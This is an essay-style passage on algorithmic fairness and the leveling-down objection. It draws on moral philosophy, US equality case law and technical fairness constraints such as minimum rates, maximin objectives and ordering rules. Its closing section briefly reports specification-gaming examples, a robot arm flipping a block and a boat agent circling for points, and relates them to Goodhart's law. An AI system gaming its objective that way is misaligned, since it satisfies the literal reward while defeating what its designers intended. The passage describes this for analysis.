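Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that much of the objection's appeal comes from a broader premise, that nothing can make an outcome better or worse in any way unless it is better or worse for someone. Temkin calls this the Slogan, and Parfit calls it the Person-affecting Claim. If it is true, the objection succeeds. Leveling down is better for no one, so it is not better in any way, and equality therefore has no value in itself.

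Temkin rejects the premise that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. He imagines a generation that can either use up its natural resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later. The children born later would be different people, with better lives than those born now. Most people think using up the resources is the worse policy, even though it is worse for no one, since the children born now would otherwise not exist.

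Temkin's other main example is an afterlife in which the worst murderers fare better than the saints. If the murderers' situation improves and the saints' doesn't change, nobody is worse off, yet the change seems bad in some way. The philosopher John Broome replied that the injustice itself harms the saints. Temkin then removed the saints from the example, leaving only murderers who live far better than they deserve. He thinks this is still unjust, and the injustice can hardly be bad for the people who benefit from it. Broome sees no injustice there, because he thinks desert determines only how people should fare relative to one another.

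Even if Temkin is right, someone can reject the Person-affecting Claim and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Parfit thought the claim had less force than his objection and could not strengthen it, so it is Temkin's interpretation that the objection relies on the claim. Temkin says he doesn't understand Parfit's position. He thinks that without the claim, critics are just denying what telic egalitarians believe. Parfit considered the objection powerful but not decisive. The two disagree about whether unfairness can be bad when it harms no one, and neither offers an argument likely to persuade someone with the opposite intuition.

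### Equality as one value among several

Pluralists accept that leveling down is good in one way but deny that it is good overall. Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is blind, but he would not blind anyone, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit uses numerical examples to show that this view can still affect real choices.

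| Outcome | Level of one half | Level of the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gain for some, loss for none | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Gain for some, loss for others | 70 | 200 | 135 |

A "moderate" egalitarian can prefer the second outcome to the first because the extra well-being outweighs the inequality. The same person can prefer the first to the third, although the third has the higher average. This person cares about equality but never favors leveling down on balance.

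Parfit (2012) later argued that this does not escape the objection, because a theory can be right about which outcome is better overall and still make implausible claims about what makes outcomes better.

Refusing to level down can also limit how much weight a pluralist gives equality. Suppose 1,000 people are equally well off and one of them gains a unit of well-being. Total well-being rises by 1, but inequality rises by 999 if we measure it by adding up how far each person is below the best-off one. A pluralist who never wants to level down must then give a unit of inequality less than 1/999 of the weight of a unit of well-being. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that pluralists face this limit if the badness of inequality is a sum of individual complaints. They can avoid it by measuring inequality differently.

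Christiano and Braynen (2008), in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, instead change what equality requires. Their ideal takes the distribution with the highest average welfare and divides its benefits equally. A distribution is more unjust the further it is from this ideal. If there is enough for everyone to have 150, a society where half the people have 100 and half have 150 is closer to the ideal than one where everyone has 100. Moving toward the ideal can still mean taking from the better off, but an outcome that is better for some and worse for none is always less unjust.

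### What would other theories ask of a classifier?

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but they give no weight to the gap between people. Parfit offers the analogy that people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. On this view, lowering A's acceptance rate achieves nothing unless it benefits someone.

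When places are limited, a prioritarian would ask who gains and how badly off they are. In the 240-loan version of the running example, equalizing acceptance rates loses 36 expected successful loans in A and gains 24 in B. Ignoring the harm of defaults, this is worthwhile only if a successful loan in B matters at least 1.5 times as much as one in A. That depends on how poor the borrowers are, not on which group had the lower acceptance rate. If the people who lost loans in A were poorer than those who gained them in B, a prioritarian would oppose the change.

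Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough and don't object to inequality above that level. For a classifier, they might require that every group have an acceptance rate of at least 40%. The lender could meet this by raising B to 40% and leaving A at 60%. But a group's rate is only a rough substitute for whether each person has enough, because a person can be destitute in a group that is doing well on average.

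Neither theory proves that equality has no value in itself. Temkin reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that prioritarians also depart from person-affecting thinking. They believe that a benefit improves the world more if it goes to a worse-off person than if it goes to a better-off one, even though both would gain the same amount. A prioritarian therefore needs a reason other than person-affecting thinking to reject telic egalitarianism.

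### The case against leveling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers have become strict egalitarians, who value only equality, by default. Researchers measure gaps between groups because gaps are easy to measure, and seldom explain why closing them matters more than improving people's lives. The paper gives four arguments against leveling down:

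- It needlessly harms the better-off group when good performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for people, which can stigmatize them and weaken solidarity between groups.
- It wastes an opportunity to address long-standing inequalities, which equality law and fairness research are supposed to do.
- It conflicts with many theories of justice, including pluralism, prioritarianism and sufficientarianism.

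The argument from needless harm is the most convincing, but its strength depends on the setting. The argument from theories of justice is also strong when nobody gains. But if the lender moves both groups to 40%, a prioritarian might welcome the new loans in group B and object only to the rejections in group A.

The argument about stigma relies mainly on legal cases in which officials openly withdrew a benefit rather than share it. An optimizer may reject borderline applicants without anyone noticing, so its decisions need not send the same message. Concern about stigma can also support leveling down. In *Levelling Down*, Wolff (2000) argues that leveling down is sometimes right when an inequality has a symbolic meaning, even if the worst off gain nothing. For example, a workplace might close an unneeded men-only lounge because keeping it signals to women that they don't belong.

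The argument about a wasted opportunity assumes that people would otherwise do something better. This assumption is reasonable if the developer can collect more data or add places, but less reasonable if the only alternative is to leave the gap as it is.

### When taking something away helps others

Some benefits are valuable partly because other people don't have them. *Priority and Position* quotes the philosophers Brighouse and Swift, who say that with such "positional" goods, the only way to give more to some people is to give less to others. Suppose a hiring website gives a "top candidate" badge to 180 of the 300 people in group A and 60 of the 300 in group B, and employers choose 120 badge holders at random for interviews.

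| Badges in A | Badges in B | Interviews for A | Interviews for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 180 | 180 | 60 | 60 |

Removing 120 badges from A doubles B's interviews, although nobody in B gains a badge. Giving B 120 more badges has the same effect, and A loses just as many interviews even though nobody in A loses a badge. The two changes are equivalent for the people looking for work, although counting only badges would make the second row look like leveling down and the third like leveling up. A cancer diagnosis is different, because one patient's diagnosis is no less useful when another patient gets one too.

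A shortage of places can also justify making one group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of college sports, where prestigious men's teams have historically received much more money than women's teams. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund everyone at that level, so cutting some of the men's funding may be the only way to reach a fair baseline. They call this "levelling the playing field" and accept it in principle, but doubt that it justifies what fairness methods usually do, because a classifier typically has no information about how many places are available. The people who deploy it often know the limit, though, and could include it in the objective.

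Lower accuracy may not make a group worse off when a system harms people by working well. Suppose a government uses cameras to identify peaceful protesters and recognizes 90% of them in one group and 60% in another. The first group is worse off because a larger share of its protesters is recognized. Requiring closer matches for that group until its rate also fell to 60% would protect some of its members, but switching the cameras off would help both groups more.

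The type of error also matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that when police use facial recognition to find people with outstanding warrants, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. Lowering accuracy by adding false matches would therefore hurt innocent people, while adding missed matches might benefit the people being sought at the expense of crime victims. A developer can't tell whether a loss of accuracy is harmful without knowing what happens to people after the prediction.

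### Leveling down as a protest

In 2004, Benton County, Oregon, planned to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples. Faced with a lawsuit to prevent this, the county stopped issuing licenses to anyone until the courts decided whether the state's marriage law was valid. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat this as a justified use of leveling down. It was temporary, it was meant to extend marriage to more people, and members of the gay and lesbian community understood it as support.

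They suggest that a developer could do something similar by lowering a model's performance for the better-off group, which would make the model less profitable and push the company to improve it for everyone. This resembles the incentive defense of equalized odds, except that here the developer makes the model worse deliberately and for a limited time.

The analogy is weak if anyone uses the damaged model. Patients would receive worse diagnoses while the company decided what to do, and they might never learn why. Refusing to release the model puts pressure on the company without that harm, though it also withholds a useful tool. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that leveling down does not prompt reform by itself. When an optimizer lowers performance because that is the easiest way to meet a constraint, the process includes no step for restoring it.

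### When is a fairness measure the right one?

Whether a particular gap between groups should be closed depends on why it exists and how the decision affects people. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) offers a framework for working this out. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The framework distinguishes people's innate potential, the abilities or conditions they actually develop, the recorded data, the model's predictions, and the resulting benefit or harm. A gap can appear between each of these and the next.

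| Where the gap arises | Example | Measure it could justify | Why enforcing the measure can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between potential and actual characteristics | One group has had worse schools | Demographic parity, if potential is equal and everyone selected benefits | Selection may harm some people |
| Between actual characteristics and data | Biased managers give one group lower appraisals | Demographic parity, if the groups are in fact equally qualified | The bias may affect some members more than others |
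| Between data and predictions | Health indicators predict a disease less well for one sex | Equalized odds | Changing thresholds doesn't improve the predictions |
| Between predictions and their effects | A job interview is worth more to an unemployed person | No standard measure in general | Someone has to estimate the value to each group |

The framework extends one by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, which considered the causes of inequality but not the effects of a prediction. To show why those effects matter, Weerts and colleagues imagine two groups with the same innate potential to develop a disease, one of which has a higher risk because its members can't get nutritious food. This is unjust, so the causes alone might seem to support demographic parity, but equal treatment rates would mean giving preventive treatment to fewer people in the higher-risk group. When a treatment helps only people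 who need it and has severe side effects for everyone else, equal treatment rates don't produce equal benefits.

Weerts and colleagues also apply the framework to the random mistakes that equalized odds can require in the better-predicted group. When interviews are limited, each mistaken rejection frees an interview for someone from the other group, and past injustice may give that group a claim to it. In disease detection, the mistakes help nobody, so only someone who values equality for its own sake could defend them.

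Even in the interview case, they question whether random decisions are a proportionate way to help, because two equally qualified people can get different results. The framework also depends on claims that the data cannot settle, especially about innate potential. Two developers with the same records could reach opposite conclusions about demographic parity because one attributes the gap to unequal schooling and the other to free choices. The framework does at least require them to state the assumption they disagree about.

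### Equality by withdrawal in the Supreme Court

Mittelstadt and colleagues say that American equality law has repeatedly accepted leveling down because it emphasizes equal treatment. Three Supreme Court decisions only partly support this claim.

In the early 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, had four public swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents. After federal courts ruled that its segregated recreation facilities were unconstitutional, the city integrated its parks, golf courses and zoo, but stopped operating all five pools. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that closing the pools to everyone did not deny Black residents equal protection, and that the Constitution did not require a city to run pools. He also wrote that racist motives among officials were not grounds for striking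 down the closures, partly because motives are hard to establish. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the closures expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to associate with white people.

*Palmer* is the clearest example of the harm that equal treatment can conceal. The closures kept everyone out of the city's pools, but only Black residents had reason to take them as an insult. Later decisions made discriminatory purpose central to equal protection cases, which weakens Justice Black's reasoning about motives, though the Court has not overruled *Palmer*.

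*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) had the opposite result. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written and oral tests for promotion. On the captain's test, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed. The Black pass rate was about 59% of the white rate, well below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to captain or lieutenant. The city discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit over their racial effects, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

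The Court ruled for them five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself discrimination under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The city could defend its decision only with a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the tests appeared relevant to the job and the city had not shown that an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative was available. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent pointed out that nobody else had been promoted in place of the successful candidates. This helped the city's legal case, but it also matters morally, because it meant that the successful candidates had lost their chance without any immediate gain for Black firefighters.

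*Ricci* matters for hiring software because Kennedy connected the discarded results to a separate rule in Title VII, which forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race. That rule is a serious obstacle to separate thresholds in hiring, whether they make a group better or worse off. Kennedy added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

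In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Court itself chose the harsher rule. Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962 to an unmarried American father. The father could pass on citizenship at birth only if he had lived in the United States for ten years, including five after the age of 14, and he had left 20 days too early. An unmarried American mother would have needed only one continuous year. Ginsburg, writing for the Court, held that the difference was unconstitutional because it relied on outdated assumptions about mothers and fathers.

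A lower court had extended the one-year rule to fathers and declared Morales-Santana a citizen. The Supreme Court accepted his equality argument but reversed that remedy, so he did not get citizenship. Ginsburg explained that a court can cure unequal treatment by extending a benefit or withdrawing it, and must choose the remedy the legislature would have preferred. Courts usually extend the benefit, but the one-year rule was an exception, and extending it would have favored the children of unmarried parents over those of married ones. She concluded that Congress would have kept the longer general requirement, by then five years. That requirement would now also apply to children born to unmarried mothers in the future, unless Congress chose a different rule for everyone.

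## Which constraints rule these solutions out, and at what cost?

A court that finds unequal treatment can extend a benefit or withdraw it. A developer can settle that choice in advance by replacing the equality requirement with one that is no easier to meet when the benefit is withdrawn. A system can also choose the wrong people for the benefit, and preventing that takes a separate rule.

### A minimum rate for every group

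Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which require a chosen statistic $M$ to reach at least some level $m$ in every group $g$:

$$M(g) \ge m \quad \text{for every } g$$

The statistic can be the acceptance rate, recall or precision. Lowering A's rate never helps satisfy this constraint, because B's requirement doesn't depend on A. These are the most accurate ways to meet several constraints in the running example.

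| Constraint | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap in points | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 | 474 (79%) |
| Demographic parity | 40% | 40% | 0 | 450 (75%) |
| At least 40% of each group | 60% | 40% | 20 | 462 (77%) |
| At least 60% of each group | 60% | 60% | 0 | 426 (71%) |
| At least 80% of each group | 80% | 80% | 0 | 354 (59%) |

The 40% minimum allows the policy that demographic parity ruled out earlier. That policy is better for A and no worse for B, but it leaves a gap of 20 points. A 60% minimum closes the gap but reduces accuracy more than parity does. Above 60%, both groups' rates rise together and accuracy falls quickly.

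Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments on the Adult income data. In the first, they traced the best trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity, and the better-off group's selection rate fell steadily as parity improved. When they enforced a minimum selection rate instead, the worse-off group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose. The second experiment used the true negative rate and gave similar but noisier results. They plotted results on the training data because new data would have made the curves harder to read, so the experiments show how the constraint works but not how reliably it holds for new people.

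They also raised women's selection rate to the level that parity would have given them, without changing any decisions about men. Accuracy for women stayed above or close to that for men. This result corresponds to the 40% minimum in the table. However, minimum rates typically reduce accuracy more than an equality constraint that achieves the same level of equality.

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) described this idea before it had its name, using the terms "minimum coverage", a preset rate of benefit for each group, and "minimum accuracy". It warned that when one group is much harder to classify than another, a useless classifier may be the only one that gives equal results.

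Someone still has to choose the statistic and the level. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that leveling up leaves open what should be above the minimum, just as egalitarianism leaves open what should be equal. The choice matters. In the running example, a minimum precision of 80% would not help B, because both groups already meet it.

A minimum acceptance rate also doesn't determine which applicants are accepted. The lender could fill all of B's 120 places with people from the 0.2 band and expect 24 successes instead of 78. Accuracy would drop to 59%, so an optimizer maximizing accuracy would not do this, but a malicious lender might. Adding a minimum precision of 60% would limit the damage by capping the 0.2 band at 30 of the 120 places. A lender can check precision because it learns which of its borrowers repay.

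If places are limited, meeting a minimum rate can require accepting fewer people from A, but only by as many as B needs to reach its minimum. With 240 loans and a 30% minimum, the lender would accept 150 people from A and 90 from B and expect 192 successes, compared with 198 without a constraint and 186 under parity. The lender could not meet a 50% minimum, because that would need 300 loans. In advertising, splitting a budget between groups works similarly, by reserving money for each group.

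Minimum rates can also improve the predictions of an ensemble, which combines several models, for example by majority vote. *OxEnsemble* (2025) enforces a minimum recall for each group in every member, and proves that combining the members is sure to help if the minimum exceeds 50% and their errors are independent. Three independent models that each detect 70% of a group's cancers would detect 78% by majority vote. If each detected only 40%, they would detect 35% by majority vote. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, which weakens the benefit.

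### Maximizing the result of the worst-off group

Another approach is to choose the rule under which the worst-off group does best:

$$\max_{\text{rules}} \; \min_{g} \; M(g)$$

Researchers often call this objective "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls. Lowering the better-off group's rate doesn't improve the result, so the objective gives no reason to level down. But if $M$ is the acceptance rate, accepting everyone maximizes the objective, so developers combine it with the decision maker's own losses.

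Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare two such combinations. The optimizer minimizes

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{lender's loss} + \lambda \times F$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness. In the egalitarian version, $F$ is the difference between two groups' rejection rates. In the Rawlsian version, it is the higher of the two rates. They prove that raising $\lambda$ never lowers either group's acceptance rate in the Rawlsian version, while in the egalitarian version it can lower the better-off group's.

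In the running example, rejecting a member of A at 0.6 and accepting a member of B at 0.4 each reduce the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2 and narrow the gap by a third of a point, so they score equally under an objective that penalizes the gap. If the penalty depends only on B's rejection rate, rejecting the member of A still loses 0.2 correct decisions but does not reduce the penalty.

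The proof requires that the lender can set a threshold for each group, that scores are spread smoothly, and that the chance of repayment rises with the score within each group. It also requires that being accepted never leaves anyone worse off, which is doubtful for loans that end in default. The result still held approximately on American credit scores, which did not fully meet these conditions. The Rawlsian version kept the threshold for white applicants near 600, while the egalitarian version raised it to 700 when $\lambda$ was about 0.4. Both lowered the threshold for Black applicants.

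Valdrighi and colleagues then simulated what happens when these people apply again, assuming that repayment raises a person's score and default lowers it. Under the Rawlsian version, the lender recovered some of its initial cost. In one simulation, every weight below 0.19 produced less fairness and larger later losses for the lender than some higher weight, which lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580.

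The lender's gain doesn't always benefit borrowers. In another simulation, scores could only fall, and accepting more Black applicants still improved later accuracy. More of them had defaulted, which lowered their scores and made it easier to reject them correctly the next time. This false improvement disappeared when the lender's loss counted only the outcomes of the loans it made.

As with minimum rates, the result depends on what the developer measures. In the running example, accuracy is 80% in A and 78% in B, and neither can go higher with these scores. Maximizing the worst-off group's accuracy would therefore change nothing, even though only 20% of B gets a loan.

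When resources are limited, the choice of fairness criterion can also determine which group gets most of them. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* shows that a group with a higher base rate gets more resources under equal opportunity than under an objective that maximizes the worst-off group's outcome. With 240 loans, equal opportunity would give about 126 to A and 114 to B, for 187 expected successes. Maximizing the number of successful loans in whichever group has fewer would give about 93 to A and 147 to B, for 167.

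Worst-off objectives can harm a group if they compare the wrong quantities. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) studies a single model that predicts income from age for white and non-white workers in North Dakota. One existing method minimizes the largest gap between any group's result and the best result possible for that group. Age was much more useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes, so the method fitted the model mainly to them. Its predictions for white workers were worse than guessing the average.

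Han and colleagues instead maximize the smallest relative improvement:

$$\rho_g = \frac{\text{baseline error}_g - \text{error}_g}{\text{baseline error}_g - \text{lowest possible error}_g}$$

This gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues prove that no group does worse than the baseline. But the baseline is a simple default such as the average, so a group may still do worse than under the model already in use.

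### Forbidding any group to lose

A minimum rate does not protect a group that starts well above it. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, present a toolkit of the same name that can guarantee a minimum recall for every group. With a minimum of 60%, however, recall in A could fall from 86% to 60% without breaking the constraint. A stricter rule forbids any decrease:

$$M_{\text{after}}(g) \ge M_{\text{before}}(g) \quad \text{for every } g$$

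*Yielding Fairness* (2026) applies a similar rule, requiring the level of objections in each group to fall or stay the same. It argues against penalizing the gap between groups because, even though more objections are worse, the penalty can reward an increase in objections from the group that had fewer.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining this rule with equality to make leveling down impossible. In the running example, parity would then require accepting at least 60% of B, and the number of correct decisions would fall to 426.

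The rule has a very different effect if it protects accuracy. Raising B's acceptance rate to 40% lowers accuracy in B from 78% to 74%, so the rule would forbid it. The model already has the highest accuracy its scores allow in both groups, so any change of threshold counts as harm. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) takes a related approach, choosing the classifier with the smallest gap among those that are not Pareto-dominated. If performance is measured by accuracy, the unconstrained classifier is the only one here that qualifies, so B would gain nothing from this approach either.

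Protecting accuracy makes more sense when the developer can improve the model. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested fairness methods on seven image datasets under the condition that no group's error exceed its error under an ordinary model. Many methods did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model. The most consistent gains came from combining techniques that make the training images more varied, which narrowed the gaps between groups without reducing performance. The ordinary model also has to be chosen carefully, because almost any method can avoid harm relative to a badly trained one.

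Forbidding losses also protects advantages that a group should not have had. When places are limited, it can prevent any improvement, since B can then gain only if A loses or the budget grows.

In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) estimate how much larger a budget might have to be. They studied where to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the emissions of coal-fired power plants. They used data from 459 American plants and the records of about 2.2 million Medicare patients to estimate how many deaths each scrubber would prevent in poorer and less poor areas. One scrubber affects both kinds of area because wind carries pollution a long way.

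Excluding Pareto-dominated policies does not necessarily protect a group from a loss. The method considered only policies that were not Pareto-dominated, and looked among them for the smallest difference in benefit between poorer and less poor areas. The less poor areas still benefited less than they would have under the policy that saved the most lives.

The researchers then set a minimum benefit for the less poor areas, equal to what those areas would get if the government spent 20% of the cost of equipping every plant and tried only to save as many lives as possible. Finding a fair policy now required a budget of at least 30%. When they based the minimum on a 50% budget, it required at least 60%. Equipping every plant would cost an estimated $48.8 billion, so each ten-point increase comes to about $4.9 billion. The true increase may be smaller, since they tested budgets mostly in steps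 of ten percentage points. The difference between the areas was also larger than without the minimum.

### Accepting stronger candidates first

None of these constraints prevents cherry-picking. That requires an ordering rule, under which nobody gets in ahead of a stronger candidate from the same group. If $p(x)$ is a person's probability of being qualified and $t_g$ is the group's threshold, the rule is

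$$\text{accept if } p(x) > t_g, \qquad \text{reject if } p(x) < t_g$$

with a lottery allowed among people exactly at the threshold. Individual fairness, by contrast, doesn't require better candidates to do better.

The ordering rule blocks different solutions than the other constraints do, as the running example shows. "No losses" here means that neither group's acceptance rate falls.

| Solution | Parity | 40% minimum | No losses | Ordering rule |
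|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A to 20% and leave B alone | Met | Broken | Broken | Met |
| Leave A alone and accept 120 members of B at 0.2 | Broken | Met | Met | Broken |
| Leave A alone and accept B's strongest 120 | Broken | Met | Met | Met |
| Accept everyone | Met | Met | Met | Met |

A minimum rate and the ordering rule together exclude the first two solutions. They don't exclude accepting everyone, so the system still needs an objective that counts mistakes.

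The ordering rule does not lower the best possible score under demographic parity or equal opportunity, because at least one of the best solutions already follows it. Under predictive parity it can, and in the earlier example with 3,000 people in B, it lowered the best score from 895 to 828. If one group's ROC curve lies entirely below the other's, the only ways to satisfy both equalized odds and the ordering rule are to accept everyone or accept no one.

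Minimum rates and worst-off objectives don't always lead to the right order either. Wilms and Heitz show that the best rules can include upper thresholds when the fairness measure reflects how much people benefit from a decision. This can happen when weaker candidates benefit more, for example from an interview that includes useful advice.

The rule also depends on accurate scores. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) warn in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* that a calibrated classifier can treat qualified people unfairly within their own group. Suppose that 70 of the 100 people who score 0.7 are qualified, as are 60 of the 100 who score 0.6. Both scores are calibrated for the population as a whole.

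| Score | Men qualified | Women qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 0.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

A threshold of 0.65 would accept the weaker women and reject the stronger ones. Giving all 200 people a score of 0.65 would remove the reversal but make the scores less informative. Okati and colleagues developed an algorithm that changes a calibrated classifier as little as possible to prevent such reversals. On US census survey data, it often made predictions only slightly coarser and changed shortlist sizes only slightly.

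### Scores first, policy afterwards

Favier and Calders recommend that developers stop treating fairness as something to optimize. Developers should first build a classifier with calibrated scores, then decide how to use the scores, whether to correct for bias in the data or to carry out affirmative action. In the running example, the lender would publish its estimates and then announce that it will accept at least 40% of each group, strongest candidates first. Anyone could see that the policy results in 12 fewer correct decisions and argue about whether that is justified.

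This advice makes the value judgment visible and avoids the risk that training a model to be fair can hide cherry-picking in its scores. It also fits the finding that separate thresholds are optimal under several constraints, so a more complicated method often performs no better.

Calibrated scores can still be biased, because calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, and those records may be wrong or reflect unfair conditions. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that credit scores and repayment records may reflect structural inequality. Suppose that the members of B who scored 0.4 defaulted more often only because lenders had charged them higher interest, and that 60% would repay on ordinary terms. Lending to them on those terms would then add 12 correct decisions instead of removing 12, so the fairness policy would correct a mistake.

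Favier and Calders answer that accurate scores at least let developers measure the bias. This is only partly true, because developers need evidence from outside the records to find the errors in them. And if the bias changes how people rank within a group, no threshold can correct it. Keeping the scores separate from the policy is still useful, because people can then dispute each on its own.

### Why separate thresholds are legally risky

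Announcing a separate threshold for each group also makes the policy easier to challenge in court. US lawyers distinguish disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unequal effects, from disparate treatment, in which a decision maker deliberately treats people differently because of their race or sex. Separate thresholds are disparate treatment, because two people with the same score can get different decisions depending on their group.

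In hiring, Title VII forbids different cutoffs for different groups on employment-related tests, even when they would help a disadvantaged group. Congress added this rule in 1991, and Justice Kennedy cited it in *Ricci*. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. It makes an exception for special credit programs, but those run by for-profit lenders must meet standards set by regulators. Public bodies also face constitutional limits, which the Supreme Court applied strictly in 2023 when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

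The federal government's retreat in 2026 from disparate-impact rules removes some of the pressure to reduce unequal effects, but it leaves in place the statutory bans on deliberate differences in treatment, so separate thresholds are no safer than before. Valdrighi and colleagues, whose policies use separate thresholds, caution that the law may restrict such thresholds in areas such as lending.

Hiding people's groups from the system may not stop it from treating them differently. When OxonFair has no record of people's groups, it can estimate them with a second classifier and set a threshold for each estimated group. People are then still treated differently because of the race or sex the software attributes to them.

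A minimum rate sometimes avoids the need for separate thresholds. In the running example, the lender can accept everyone who scores 0.4 or above. This raises B's rate to 40%, leaves A's at 60% and keeps 462 correct decisions. A court could still ask whether the lender chose the threshold for racial reasons, but people with the same score would get the same decision. *Yielding Fairness* likewise describes a rule that needs no group information at decision time, provided the scores don't use any.

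This solution loses only 12 correct decisions here because nobody in A has a score of 0.4. If 60 of A's members had scores of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the lower threshold would admit them too. B's rate would still reach 40%, but the policy would lose 24 correct decisions, and A's rate would rise to 80%, leaving the gap at 40 points.

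## Is this specification gaming if the optimizer is so weak?

A minimum rate works by stating a requirement that an equality constraint leaves out. If an optimizer finds a bad solution that still meets the constraint because of that omission, AI researchers might call the result specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same ones.

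Those agents learned by trial and error over many attempts, but leveling down can come from a calculation that fits on a sheet of paper, which makes "gaming" sound like the wrong word.

### How weak is the optimizer?

Without lotteries, the lender in the running example has four threshold rules to choose from in each group: accept no one, accept only people at 0.9, accept the next band as well, or accept everyone. Only three of the 16 combinations give the groups equal acceptance rates.

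| Shared acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 318 (53%) |
| 40% | 450 (75%) |
| 100% | 282 (47%) |

The optimizer compares three numbers and picks the largest. The linear program that Dwork and colleagues used for individual fairness is a bigger calculation of the same kind. Neither involves a plan, a model of the auditor, or any information about why the lender wants equal rates.

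The optimizer is weak only in this sense. It is very good at its narrow task, and on a problem this small it always finds the best answer.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which first appeared in 1975. He argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known version, about measures that become targets, came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a collapse can happen.

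| Variant | What goes wrong | Closest fairness example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise | A developer picks the model that happened to look fairest on one sample |
| Extremal | Extreme values of the measure occur in unusual situations, where it no longer tracks the goal | The gap is zero because the lender accepts no one |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal | A judge's decisions change which defendants count as qualified |
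| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A hostile lender accepts unqualified members of a minority |

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, give a clear example of the regressional variant. They trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data to reduce the gap in acceptance rates between men and women, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression did worst on average, with a gap of about 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on its best split the gap was only 6.7 points, smaller than any other model's on that split. A developer who tested the models on only one split could have chosen the least fair one by chance.

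Leveling down is harder to classify because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship between a goal and its measure, and the gap between two groups never determined how well either group was doing. The closest match is metric manipulation, a type of causal effect in which someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not improve their learning. Lowering A's acceptance rate likewise does not help B, but it also denies loans to people in A who would have received them.

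Cherry-picking under predictive parity fits even less well. It can happen even when the lender knows everyone's exact probability of repaying, so that there is no noise to select for. It also doesn't require an extreme value of precision or a hidden goal on anyone's part.

The self-fulfilling prophecy fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law only when the decision maker is hostile. Xu and Strohmer use the term for random, careless and malicious selection. A college that picks minority applicants at random isn't optimizing anything within that group, so its failure isn't really a Goodhart effect. The prison example from Blandin and Kash is a causal effect, and it can occur without hostility.

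### Who optimizes, and what did the author leave out?

A more useful classification looks at who or what does the optimizing and which requirement is missing.

| Failure | Who or what optimizes | What the author left out |
|---|---|---|
| Leveling down | A solver | How high the shared rate should be, and that no group should lose needlessly |
| Cherry-picking under predictive parity | A solver | That stronger candidates come first |
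| Random mistakes under equalized odds | A solver | Often nothing, because the constraint itself can require the mistakes |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | A person, if it is deliberate | Which members of the group to accept |
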